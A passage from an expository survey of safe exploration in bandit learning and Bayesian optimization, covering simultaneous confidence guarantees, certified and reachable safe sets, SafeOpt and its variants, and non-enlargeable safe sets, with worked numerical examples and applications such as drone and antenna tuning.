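A different kind of certificate applies to one action at a time, such as "this action is safe with 95% confidence". Suppose a machine has 100 unrelated settings, all unsafe, and the operator tests each one separately on a spare part. Each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe setting. On average five settings pass, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. If the operator then runs a setting that passed, it will be unsafe, even though each test had the promised error rate.

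The trouble comes from choosing an action because it passed. For safety in this situation, the learner needs the second of the following guarantees:

- per action: for every a and t, P( a is in P_t and f*(a) > 0 ) ≤ δ;
- simultaneous: P( for some a and t, a is in P_t and f*(a) > 0 ) ≤ δ.

*Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) draws the same distinction for estimates that an analyst updates over time. There, a guarantee that holds at all times simultaneously is equivalent to one that holds at any stopping time the analyst chooses by looking at the data.

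The certified set of Sridharan and Yoo comes with the simultaneous guarantee. The guarantee depends on a single event, which is that the oracle's error bound holds. In that event, f* stays in F_t in every round, and every certificate the learner issues is correct. This does not depend on the number of actions, so it covers all of the dial's infinitely many speeds. The operator can therefore look at the certified set first and then run at its edge every day.

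In their 2024 preprint, Sridharan and Yoo state that the inclusions hold "for any" round t with probability at least 1 − δ, which a reader could take as a separate guarantee for each round. They prove the stronger result that the inclusions hold for all rounds at once with this probability, and they say so explicitly in the 2025 version.

Even with a weaker certificate, the number of speeds would not matter much for the small machine, because one upper limit for θ covers all speeds on a given day. The number of days would matter, because if the operator computes a new 95% upper limit for θ every morning, the chance that at least one of them is too low keeps rising. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) illustrates this inflation with a standard test repeated after every new observation. If the noise follows a bell curve and the machine runs at speed 1 for ever, the limit is certain to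 fall below the true θ eventually. An operator who then moves to the fastest speed the limit allows will overload the bearing.

One remedy is to divide the risk among the rounds. In *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, each action is safe with probability at least 1 − δ/T. For a thousand rounds and δ = 0.01, the permitted risk per round is one in 100,000. With bell-curve noise, this thousandfold reduction in risk raises the required safety margin only from 2.33 to 4.26 standard errors.

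Dividing the risk is harder when the run has no fixed end, since the shares must keep shrinking. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) compares the resulting interval widths. At a single time t, an interval with error probability α has width of order √(log(1/α)/t). Simply dividing α over all times increases this to √((log t + log(1/α))/t). The paper removes most of the extra width by updating the interval only when the number of readings has doubled. A million readings then need only about 20 updates, and each interval remains valid until the next one.

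Intervals that hold at all rounds simultaneously are unavoidably somewhat wider than intervals that hold at a single round. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) illustrates this by plotting both for the same data. Mathis and Waudby-Smith avoid part of the extra width by giving up validity beyond a fixed horizon, but their guarantee is only approximate and requires a large initial sample. Sridharan and Yoo also fix the number of rounds in advance, and their Reg term already accounts for covering all of them.

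### Finding the worst plausible function

To certify an action, the learner has to find the maximum of f(a) over the plausible set. For a finite class it can check every function. For linear functions there is often a formula. Hutchinson and colleagues estimate the unknown parameter vector by least squares and obtain a plausible set shaped like an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. If the constraint is θ·a ≤ b, the learner certifies a when

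θ̂·a + β‖a‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ b.

The second term is the safety margin. The number β sets the size of the ellipsoid, and the matrix V records the past actions. The margin is smaller in directions that the learner has played often. With a single parameter estimated at θ̂ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1a, the condition is again 0.6a ≤ 1.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a similar test for Gaussian processes, which give an estimate μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) at every action. In the sign convention used here, the learner certifies action a when μ(a) + βσ(a) ≤ 0. Its guarantee also covers all certified actions and all rounds simultaneously.

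Neural networks have no such formula, and a numerical search may miss the worst plausible function, in which case the learner could certify an unsafe action. An upper bound on the maximum is safer, because a bound that is too high only makes the certified set smaller.

Even a quick test takes long if there are many actions to check. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, works on a finite grid of actions, which becomes impractical beyond about three adjustable parameters. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues therefore search along one line at a time and fit a single model to the readings from all lines (*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, 2019). They used this approach to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, where electron losses must stay below a threshold.

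The possible set O_t can be harder to work with than the certified set P_t. P_t is the intersection of the safe sets of all plausible functions, and O_t is their union. With linear constraints and a convex set of actions, each safe set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. P_t is then convex too, but O_t often is not, because a union of convex sets need not be convex. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore need a loss-minimizing algorithm that can handle non-convex sets, and such algorithms are often slow.

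### Several constraints

With m constraint functions, an action is safe when all of them are at most 0. In their preprint, Sridharan and Yoo run a separate regression for each linear constraint and compute a certified set and a possible set for each. The overall certified set is the intersection of the m certified sets, and the overall possible set is the intersection of the m possible sets. Giving each regression a risk of δ/m keeps the overall risk within δ. *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides the risk this way and also among the rounds.

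Suppose the small machine also has a motor that overheats when ηa exceeds 1. The true η is 0.4, so the motor can run safely up to speed 2.5, and the bearing remains the real limit at speed 2. But if the operator knows only that η is between 0.3 and 0.7, the certified set for the motor ends at 1.43. That is below the bearing's 1.67, so the motor sets the highest speed the operator may use. The operator would gain more from readings of the motor's temperature than from more readings of the load.

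Some function classes link the constraints, for example when one unknown parameter affects both the load and the heat. The intersection of the certified sets is still the largest certifiable set, since an action belongs to it exactly when every plausible combination satisfies every constraint. The intersection of the possible sets, however, may be larger than necessary. If there are only two plausible combinations, and at some speed one breaks only the load limit and the other breaks only the heat limit, that speed is in both possible sets even though neither combination makes it safe. The intersection still contains every safe action, but the learner may waste effort on actions it could have ruled out.

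*The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (2023) treats all limits together. An unknown matrix Θ maps the action to a vector of responses, which must lie in a given safe region. The learner certifies an action if the responses lie in that region for every plausible Θ. How closely the certified set matches the true safe set depends on the shapes of the region and the action set, and on the precision of the estimate of Θ.

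In the 2025 version, Sridharan and Yoo also consider a learner that receives only the name of one constraint. Constraints that are closer to their limit, or further beyond it, are more likely to be named. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the constraint values, so adding 0.3 to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. The operator could learn that the bearing is closer to its limit than the motor without learning whether either is within its limit. If the function class contains two functions that differ by such a shift, no regression procedure can meet the error bound for both over a long run. Certification then requires further information, such as one constraint whose value the operator already knows.

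### Contexts

When the constraint depends on a context x, the certified set does too:

P_t(x) = {a in A : f(a, x) ≤ 0 for every f in F_t}.

The possible set changes in the same way, and the proofs apply to each context separately. Suppose the load on the small machine is θwa, where w is the weight of the day's material relative to a normal day. If the plausible values of θ range from 0.4 to 0.6, the sets on three days are as follows.

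| Weight w | Certified set | True safe set | Possible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 to 2.08 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 1.67 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1.11 | 0 to 1.33 | 0 to 1.67 |

Speed 1.5 can be certified as safe on a normal day but is unsafe on a heavy one, so the operator must check the weight before setting the dial, even if the plausible factors haven't changed since the day before.

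The certificate also covers weights that have never occurred. Each function in F_t is defined in every context, so if f* is in F_t, the certificate remains valid even when an adversary chooses an unfamiliar context. The adversary can, however, choose a context in which the certified set is small.

The 2024 preprint assumes one initial safe set A0 that is safe in every context, while the 2025 version allows a different set A0(x) for each context x. Before any readings, when θ may be as large as 1, the operator can safely run at speeds up to 1/w, which is 1.25 on a day with w = 0.8 and 0.67 on a day with w = 1.5. If the heaviest material has w = 1.5, a single initial set for all days would have to stop at 0.67, even on the lightest day.

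## How a certified set grows, and where limited accuracy stops it

A learner may not try an action before certifying it, so it has to learn about new actions from ones it has already certified. It repeatedly plays a certified action, uses the reading to shrink the plausible set, and checks whether the smaller set lets it certify more actions. The plausible set never grows, so certified actions stay certified.

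Each newly certified action may also give more informative readings. On the small machine, 400 days at speed 1 let the operator certify speeds up to 1.67. If the predictions continue to match θ = 0.5, another 400 days at speed 1 raise this limit to 1.75. Running at speed 1.67 for those days instead raises it to 1.81, because the same error in θ changes the load more at a higher speed.

That calculation relied on the load being proportional to speed. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, assumes only that the constraint function is smooth, and it picks actions partly for their potential to enlarge the certified set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to constraints separate from the performance the learner wants to maximize. Here the learner has to estimate performance from noisy readings too, unlike in Sridharan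 and Yoo's protocol.

### Confidence intervals from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function as random variables with a joint bell-curve distribution. Its kernel k(a, a′) gives the covariance between the values at two actions, which is usually larger the closer the actions are. After t readings z = (z_1, …, z_t), the model has an estimate and a variance for every action:

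μ_t(a) = k_t(a)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ z,

σ_t²(a) = k(a, a) − k_t(a)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ k_t(a).

The vector k_t(a) contains the covariances between a and the past actions, the matrix K_t contains those among the past actions, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance.

Suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.04, and the learner gets a single reading of −1. If another action's value has a correlation of 0.95 with the measured action's value, its estimate is −0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.36. If the correlation is 0.9, the estimate is −0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.47. With a margin of two standard deviations, the upper bounds are −0.19 and 0.08, so the reading certifies the first action but not the second.

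SafeOpt uses intervals of the form μ_{t−1}(a) ± √β_t·σ_{t−1}(a). To make them hold for all actions and all rounds simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, Berkenkamp and colleagues set

√β_t = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γ is the largest possible information gain from the readings so far, and B is an upper bound on the norm of f*, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the kernel. The function need not be random. An adversary may choose any function with norm at most B, so these functions serve as the class F.

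SafeOpt also intersects each interval with the earlier ones at the same action, so the upper bound u_t(a) on the constraint never rises and the lower bound l_t(a) never falls.

### Choosing the next action

The second ingredient is a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds the slope of the constraint function: |f*(a) − f*(a′)| ≤ L|a − a′| for any two actions. If the constraint value at a is at most −0.5 and L is 1, every action within a distance of 0.5 is safe. SafeOpt certifies actions in this way:

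P_t = {a′ in A : u_t(a) + L|a − a′| ≤ 0 for some a in P_{t−1}}.

With several constraints, an action has to pass this test for each of them.

The learner then makes two lists of certified actions. The first contains the expanders, which might enlarge the certified set. An action a is an expander if l_t(a) + L|a − a′| < 0 for some a′ outside P_t, meaning that a′ would be certified if the constraint at a took the most favourable value still possible. The second contains the potential maximizers, which might be the best actions. Each has an upper performance bound at least as high as the highest lower performance bound in the certified set.

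SafeOpt plays the action on either list with the widest interval, whether for performance or for a constraint. An action far from the edge with clearly inferior performance is on neither list, so the learner takes no readings there. Always playing the most uncertain certified action would also be safe, but the learner would then study parts of the function that affect neither the edge nor the optimum.

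At first, the most uncertain actions tend to lie near the edge of the certified set, so SafeOpt mostly explores. Later, it alternates between expanding the set and comparing the best candidates.

### The reachable safe set

To judge how far such a learner should get, Berkenkamp and colleagues ask what it could certify if it knew f* to within ε on the actions it has already certified. For one constraint, a single step of expansion takes a set S to

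R_ε(S) = S ∪ {a in A : f*(a′) + ε + L|a − a′| ≤ 0 for some a′ in S}.

Applying this operator repeatedly to A0 gives a growing sequence of sets. Its limit, R̄_ε(A0), is the reachable safe set at accuracy ε. The learner can't compute this set because its definition uses the true f*, but the set serves as a benchmark.

Let ε = 0.1 and f*(x) = x/2 − 1. This is the small machine again, with a true limit at speed 2, but the operator no longer knows that load is proportional to speed. The operator knows only that the slope is at most L = 1 and that the starting speed, x = 0, is safe.

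At speed 0 the constraint value is −1, so after allowing for an error of 0.1, the operator can count on a slack of 0.9. The load rises with a slope of at most 1, so it cannot exceed its limit before speed 0.9, and all speeds up to 0.9 are safe. The next steps work the same way from the new end of the set.

| Certified end | f* at that speed | Slack minus ε | New end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
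| 0.9 | −0.55 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | −0.325 | 0.225 | 1.575 |
| 1.575 | −0.2125 | 0.1125 | 1.6875 |

Each step moves the end from e to e/2 + 0.9, which halves the remaining distance to 1.8. The reachable safe set therefore stops at 1.8, although speeds up to 2 are safe.

Expansion stops 0.2 short of the limit because the operator knows the constraint value only to within ε = 0.1. At speed 1.8 the true value is −0.1, so the operator cannot rule out that 1.8 is already the limit. Expansion ends where the slack equals ε. The slope here is 0.5, so a slack of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 of speed. If the slope near the limit were 0.05, the same ε would exclude the last 2 units of speed.

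As long as the dial is continuous, the slope bound L affects how fast the set grows but not this end point. With L = 2, each step covers only a quarter of the remaining distance to 1.8. With L = 0.5, the true slope, the first step reaches 1.8. An L below the true slope is dangerous. With L = 0.25, the first step would reach 3.6, so the operator would certify the entire dial, including the unsafe speeds between 2 and 3.

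SafeOpt's theory assumes a finite set of actions. In that case L can also change where expansion stops, because each step must be long enough to reach the next setting. If the dial's settings are 0.1 apart, expansion stops at 1.7 with L = 1 and at 1.5 with L = 2.

Limited accuracy can also exclude much more than a strip at the edge. Suppose another machine has a resonance, so that the load rises to 95% of the limit at speed 1.2 and then falls. The slack at speed 1.2 is 0.05, so an operator with ε = 0.1 cannot get past it. A lower speed at distance d from 1.2 has a slack of less than 0.1 + Ld, which certifies only speeds less than d away, so 1.2 is never certified. With ε = 0.04 and a continuous dial, the operator can cross the resonance and reach the safe speeds beyond. On a machine with a second adjustable parameter, there might be a way around the resonance. If the load at the resonance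 exceeded the limit, this operator could not cross it even with exact readings.

### Why the set must grow unless it cannot

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that SafeOpt reaches this benchmark. Let t* be the first round t for which

t/(β_t·γ) ≥ C·(|R̄_0(A0)| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²).

The information gain γ covers all readings up to round t, and |R̄_0(A0)| is the number of actions reachable with exact knowledge. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the learner plays is safe, and from round t* on, SafeOpt recommends an action whose performance is within ε of the best in R̄_ε(A0).

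Safety follows by induction. If a is safe and u_t(a) + L|a − a′| ≤ 0, then f*(a′) ≤ f*(a) + L|a − a′| ≤ 0, so a′ is safe as well. The argument for growth has four steps:

1. While the certified set stays the same, the lists of expanders and potential maximizers can only shrink, because the intervals only get narrower. The learner keeps playing the most uncertain action on these lists. The total information available is limited, so after some number N of rounds every interval on the lists has width at most ε.
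2. Suppose the certified set P still lacks part of R̄_ε(A0). Then R_ε(P) must contain something new. Otherwise repeated expansion from P would never leave P, and repeated expansion from the smaller set A0 could not leave it either. So there is an action a outside P and an action a′ in P with f*(a′) + ε + L|a − a′| ≤ 0.
3. The lower bound at a′ is at most f*(a′), so a′ is an expander. After N rounds without growth, its interval has width at most ε, so its upper bound is at most f*(a′) + ε. By the inequality in step 2, the learner can then certify a, and the set has grown.
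4. The certified set always stays inside R̄_0(A0), since valid bounds never certify more than exact knowledge would. It can therefore grow at most |R̄_0(A0)| times, with at most N rounds between one expansion and the next.

SafeOpt does not use ε, and the theorem holds for every positive ε, so the operator in the example can get past 1.8 and approach 2 by continuing. But halving ε quadruples the right side of the bound, and the number of rounds needed to satisfy the bound grows by somewhat more than a factor of four, because β_t and γ also grow.

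The bound is very conservative. Suppose the dial in the example moves in steps of 0.01, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and the prior variance is 1. With exact knowledge, the certified set would grow to 200 speeds, from 0 to 1.99, and the right side of the bound is about 34,800. Because β_t and γ both exceed 1 here, t* is even larger. The proof allows for a set that grows by one speed at a time, but in the example the first expansions each add dozens of speeds.

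### Expanding first and optimizing later

SafeOpt compares the width of a performance interval with the width of a constraint interval, which means little if one is in metres and the other in degrees. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the comparison with a two-stage algorithm called StageOpt. In the first stage, it plays only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until all their intervals are narrower than ε. In the second stage, it looks for the best action in the certified set with an ordinary optimization method.

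The reachable set is the same as SafeOpt's, and the bound on the length of the first stage has the same form as the one above, but the order of the work is different. In a clinical trial, for example, researchers could ask patients only whether a treatment is comfortable in the first stage, and study its benefits in the second. The drawback is that the learner may use readings to expand the set in directions where the optimum does not lie.

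In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid of settings, StageOpt expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The comparison used 30 random combinations of functions, with ten starting points each and 100 rounds per run. StageOpt ended its first stage when the certified set had not grown for ten rounds, or after 80 rounds at the latest.

Sui and colleagues also used a version of StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for a patient with paralysed arms and legs. Over ten weeks they ran 564 trials, in which the patient tried to grip while a 32-channel electrode array delivered a stimulation pattern. The algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. The experiment involved only one patient, and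 the method assumes that a patient's response stays the same throughout treatment.

### Certifying without a slope bound

The Lipschitz constant L is hard to choose in practice, and the kernel already describes how quickly the function can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore also propose a version that certifies an action whenever its own upper bound u_t(a) is at most 0. The safety guarantee still holds, but the proof that the set reaches R̄_ε(A0) does not apply, because it relies on using L to certify new actions.

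*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* gives this kind of certification its own definition of the largest reachable set. Start with a set S of safe actions and consider every collection of readings that satisfies two conditions:

- the resulting intervals contain the true function at all actions, and did so after each earlier reading as well;
- on S, the margin β_t·σ_t(a), which is half the width of an interval in that paper's notation, is at most ε.

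R_ε(S) then contains the actions that all of these collections certify. The largest reachable safe set is again the limit of repeating this step, starting from one safe action. The definition includes only what the learner can be sure of once its margin on S is small enough, although a favourable series of readings might certify more. The kernel replaces L, so the set may differ from SafeOpt's.

The algorithm in that paper also chooses its actions differently from SafeOpt. If an uncertified action z is unsafe with probability p under the model, the uncertainty about its safety is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. To expand the set, the learner plays the certified action whose reading is expected to reduce this uncertainty most for some z. SafeOpt instead selects actions where the constraint value itself is uncertain. Because the new rule is based on how much a reading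 would reveal about another action's safety, it also accounts for some readings being noisier than others.

On a finite set of actions, the certified set eventually covers the largest reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ. But the bound on the number of readings is much weaker than SafeOpt's. The information the proof can guarantee from one more reading shrinks exponentially as the uncertainty falls, so this bound grows at least exponentially in 1/ε.

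In simulations, the new method did much better than this bound suggests. On 50 random functions with two parameters, it performed about as well as SafeOpt. Another test used a function that stays very close to the safety limit over a long stretch, with the best action on the far side. The new method got across, while SafeOpt was slow when L was too low or too high. SafeOpt used L only to pick expanders in this test, so a poor choice of L slowed it down without making it less safe. When half of the parameter space had noisier readings, the new method expanded further in the same number of rounds, in both four and six dimensions.

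### Flight tests with a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the version without L on a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, with overhead cameras tracking its position. They used a fixed margin of two standard deviations, which roughly limits the risk per flight but not over the whole series.

In the first test, the algorithm tuned two gains of a simple drone controller, starting from a setting that was stable but slow. On each five-second flight, the drone had to move one metre. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed clearly worse than the starting setting. In 30 flights, the algorithm mapped the safe region and found a fast, smooth controller without trying an unsafe setting.

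The next test used a more complex controller with two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. A smaller time constant makes the drone correct its position more aggressively. Safety was again defined by performance alone, measured here by the position error. The algorithm started with a time constant of 0.9 and certified values as low as 0.3, and the drone crashed. Aggressive settings amplify measurement noise, and the position error did not capture this danger.

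The team then added a second constraint, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. With this constraint, the certified set stopped growing before it reached the dangerous settings. The algorithm increased the damping instead, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant within both limits.

In the last test the drone flew circles with a radius of one metre. Its average deviation from the path had to stay within 0.2 metres, and the limit on angular velocity was unchanged. The algorithm first tuned the controller at one metre per second. The team then treated flying speed as a context and always chose the highest speed for which the algorithm had certified at least one setting. The speed rose to 1.8 metres per second, and going faster would have violated the deviation limit. The best settings at high speed had larger time constants than those at low speed, so a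 controller that was safe at one metre per second could be unsafe at 1.8.

### Cheaper expansion and borrowed readings

Finding the expanders without L takes a lot of computation. For each certified action, the learner adds an imaginary favourable reading to its model and checks whether this would certify any action outside the set. On a grid of 25 by 25 settings, half of them certified, it has to check nearly 100,000 pairs of certified and uncertified settings in each round.

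*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search over a grid with a series of numerical optimization problems. On an industrial positioning system, this cut computation to a seventh and improved tracking by 30% compared with an existing safe learning method. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) skips the search for expanders. Its learner plays the most uncertain action near the edge of the certified set. This gives the same choice as a search over the outer part of the set only under a geometric condition on how uncertainty increases towards the edge. If the condition fails, expansion may be less efficient, but the learner still plays only certified actions.

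Wang and colleagues also model the constraint as a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters, so the learner can generalize from fewer readings. They used the method to tune the six gains of an electric motor's controller. Their theoretical bound still requires readings spread over the whole reachable region. At ten values for each of the six gains, that would be a million trials, far more than anyone would run on a real motor.

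Readings from a similar system can speed up the expansion and change which actions the learner reaches. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune mobile phone antennas. Each evaluation may take a day, and a setting is unsafe if too few users get an acceptable signal. Before the first evaluation, their algorithm finds the antenna whose past data on another parameter correlate best with the new antenna's data. It then adds ten data points from that antenna's model to the new antenna's model. In one example, this produced three separate certified regions and the algorithm explored all of them, whereas a learner that starts from a single safe point may never reach regions beyond an unsafe gap.

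In simulations of 15 networks with ten starting points each, the algorithm found the best antenna tilt about seven evaluations sooner than SafeOpt, which could save a week in a real network. The gain for beam width was small. When the algorithm had to use data from the least similar antenna, it did about as well as SafeOpt, because it gives such data less weight the weaker the correlation.

These comparisons measure how quickly performance improves, not whether misleading data could certify an unsafe region. That risk matters more here than in ordinary SafeOpt, because a distant region may be certified solely from another antenna's data. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation as a future safeguard. Their formula for the reachable set does not help assess the risk either, because it omits the distance term L|a − a′|. Taken literally, it makes every setting reachable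 as soon as one known setting is safe by at least ε.

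## A safe set that cannot be enlarged

On the small machine, expansion stopped short of the true limit because the operator knew the load only to within ε, and a smaller ε would have moved the stopping point. Some safe sets do not grow even if the learner knows the constraint function exactly at every action in them. Sridharan and Yoo define such sets in Lemma 4.5 of their preprint, which became Lemma B.5 in the 2025 version. A set P* of actions is non-enlargeable if it meets two conditions:

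1. Every action in P* is safe.
2. For every action a outside P*, the class F contains a function f that equals f* everywhere on P* and has f(a) > 0.

The lemma adds a third property, a gap in losses, which matters only for regret.

By the second condition, even knowing f* exactly everywhere on P* would not be enough to certify any action outside P* as safe. Some of those actions may be safe, but for each one, some function in F agrees with f* on all of P* and makes that action unsafe.

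### Why more readings do not help

A reading at an action a in P* is f*(a) plus noise. If a function f in the class equals f* on P*, the readings would have the same distribution with f as the true constraint. The learner can remove the noise by averaging many readings, but this only reveals f*(a), which equals f(a). Even with a noiseless sensor, the learner therefore could not distinguish f from f* by taking readings in P*, because the function class contains both.

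For Sridharan and Yoo's method, this holds in every round. While the learner plays only in P*, a function that equals f* on P* is exactly as far from the oracle's predictions as f* is. It therefore stays plausible as long as f* does, so the learner never certifies the action that is unsafe under that function.

Other methods face almost the same limit. Suppose a learner starts in P* and keeps its risk of a violation below δ, whichever function in F is the true one. Suppose also that the losses carry no information about the constraint. Let a be an action outside P*, and let f be a function in F that equals f* on P* but makes a unsafe. Until the learner leaves P*, it receives the same data under f and f*, so the probability that a is its first action outside P* is also the same. Under f, taking a is a violation, so this probability is at most δ. The learner can therefore try a within its allowed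 risk, but it cannot establish beforehand that a is safe. Sridharan and Yoo's proof does not consider the possibility of taking this risk.

### Certification as an operation on sets

For any set S of actions, let F(S) be the functions in F that equal f* at every action in S, and let

C(S) = {a in A : f(a) ≤ 0 for every f in F(S)}.

C(S) is the set of actions that exact knowledge of f* on S would certify. Four facts follow from the definition:

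1. C(S) contains only safe actions, because f* itself belongs to F(S).
2. If S is safe, then C(S) contains S, because the functions in F(S) equal f* on S and are therefore at most 0 there.
3. If S′ contains S, then C(S′) contains C(S). Fewer functions match f* on the larger set, so fewer can make an action unsafe.
4. A set S is non-enlargeable exactly when C(S) = S. If S is non-enlargeable, C(S) contains S by fact 2 and nothing else by the second condition of the definition. Conversely, if C(S) = S, then S is safe by fact 1, and every action outside S is unsafe under some function in F(S).

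The sets that cannot be enlarged are the fixed points of C, the sets that C leaves unchanged. The true safe set is one of them, because C adds no unsafe action to it and removes no safe one. It is also the largest, since every fixed point contains only safe actions. But C may have smaller fixed points, and a learner that starts inside one cannot certify any action outside it.

A learner ends up with the set reached by applying C repeatedly to the initial safe set A0. Each result contains the one before. If Q is any fixed point that contains A0, then C(A0) lies inside C(Q), which is Q, and by the same argument so does every later result. With finitely many actions, the sequence stops changing at the smallest fixed point that contains A0.

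With infinitely many actions, the sequence may approach a fixed point without reaching it. In the small machine with f*(x) = x/2 − 1, suppose the operator knows only that the slope is at most 1 and that speed 0 is safe. Repeated certification extends the safe set to speed 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on. Together these sets contain every speed below 2. Knowing f* exactly on all of them also certifies speed 2, because a function with bounded slope cannot jump there, so one more application of C completes the set. In general, the smallest fixed point is the intersection of all fixed points that contain A0. This intersection is itself a fixed point because it is safe, so C does not shrink it, and by fact 3 C cannot extend it outside any of the sets that form it.

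A safe set that cannot be enlarged is maximal only in the sense that certification adds nothing to it. It may be much smaller than the true safe set. In control theory, "maximal" instead refers to the largest set of states in which a system can remain forever.

### The set a learner reaches in the long run

Sridharan and Yoo construct P* by running a learner that always plays the certified action with the largest width, then taking the union of all the sets it certifies. They assume that the eluder dimension is finite at every accuracy and that the oracle's error bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The width at each certified action then shrinks to zero, so in the limit the learner knows f* on P*. They conclude that no action outside P* is safe under every function that matches f* on P*.

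That last step needs an unstated condition. Suppose there are two actions, the learner starts at action 1, and the true values are f* = (−0.5, −0.1). The class also contains the functions f_n = (−0.5 + 1/n, 0.4) for n = 2, 3, 4, …. Exact knowledge at action 1 would rule out every f_n and certify action 2, so the set {1} can be enlarged. But after any finite number of noisy readings, the functions f_n with large n remain plausible, and action 2 is unsafe under them, so the learner stays at action 1 forever. The eluder dimension here is at most 2 because there are only two actions.

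The gap largely closes if F contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its functions. In the example, F then contains (−0.5, 0.4), and {1} becomes non-enlargeable because this function matches f* at action 1. The learner may still miss actions exactly at the limit, like speed 2 on the small machine. The example does not undermine Sridharan and Yoo's conclusion that safe learning can fail, because the learner is stuck either way.

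### Three actions

The smallest interesting case has three actions and three candidate functions. The learner knows at the start that action 1 is safe.

| Function | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f* (true) | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| f′ | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| f″ | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

All three actions are safe. Readings at action 1 rule out f″, whose value there is −0.3 instead of −0.5. Action 2 is safe under both remaining functions, so the learner certifies it. But f′ matches f* at actions 1 and 2, so readings there cannot rule it out, and the learner never certifies action 3. The fixed points are {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, and the learner stays in {1, 2}.

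Suppose Reg is 1 and the oracle's predictions are exactly right. Each round at action 1 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the total for f″, so that total exceeds 1 after 26 rounds. The total for f′ is still zero after a million rounds.

If the value of f′ at action 2 were −0.4 instead of −0.2, the learner would certify action 2 as before, and after 26 rounds there it would also have ruled out f′ and could certify action 3. The change gives the learner a safe action at which f′ and f* differ, without making action 3 any safer under f′. With a value of −0.21, the learner could still certify action 3, but only after 10,001 rounds at action 2.

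For finite action sets, Sridharan and Yoo assume a condition that rules out stuck sets of this kind. In the preprint, any two functions that are safe on A0 must differ by at least some Δ₀ > 0 at an action in A0. The 2025 version states the condition for every collection of functions in F that includes f*. If some action is safe under at least one function in the collection but not under all of them, then the width must be at least Δ₀ at some action that is safe under all of them.

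Under the later condition, no fixed point is strictly smaller than the true safe set. If Q is a fixed point, the actions safe under every function in F(Q) are exactly those in Q, and the width on Q is zero. The condition, applied to F(Q), then implies that no action outside Q is safe under any of these functions. Since f* is one of them, Q contains every safe action.

The original three-action example violates both conditions. The changed example satisfies the later condition with Δ₀ = 0.2 but violates the earlier one because f* and f′ still have the same value at action 1. The earlier condition requires the initial safe set to separate all the functions by itself, while the later one lets the learner separate some of them using actions it certifies as safe during learning.

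### A starting action that reveals nothing

The operator C also explains Sridharan and Yoo's example, in which the constraint is f·a ≤ 0, f has length at most 1, and the learner knows only that a = 0 is safe. Every function in the class matches f* at a = 0, and any other action a is unsafe if f is the unit vector in the direction of a. Hence C({0}) = {0}, and the learner can never add an action to its safe set, even though the eluder dimension is small.

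Unless f* is zero, the true safe set is half of the space. A single further safe action may be enough to reach all of it. Suppose there are at least two dimensions and the learner also knows that some action u of length 1 is safe. If readings at u give f*·u = −0.6, then f* is −0.6u plus an unknown part perpendicular to u. That part has length at most 0.8, because f* has length at most 1. For an action of length r at angle φ to u, the constraint value is therefore at most

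r(−0.6 cos φ + 0.8 sin φ),

which is at most 0 for angles up to about 37 degrees. The learner can certify this whole cone. Since the cone contains actions in enough independent directions to determine f*, the next application of C gives the full true safe set.

If f*·u is exactly 0, the extra action helps far less. The unknown part of f* perpendicular to u can then have any length up to 1, and C({0, u}) contains only the multiples of u. These form another fixed point, so the learner again cannot enlarge the safe set.

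### Two safe intervals with a gap between them

Suppose the small machine has a longer dial, from 0 to 6. The constraint function is still x/2 − 1 up to speed 3, where a resonance brings it to 0.5. It then falls to −0.5 at speed 5 and rises to 0 at speed 6. The safe speeds are those from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 6. The operator knows only that the slope is at most 1, so F contains every function with this property.

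If S includes its end points, the largest value that a function in F(S) can take at speed a is the smallest value of f*(s) + |a − s| over s in S. Therefore

C(S) = {a in A : f*(s) + |a − s| ≤ 0 for some s in S}.

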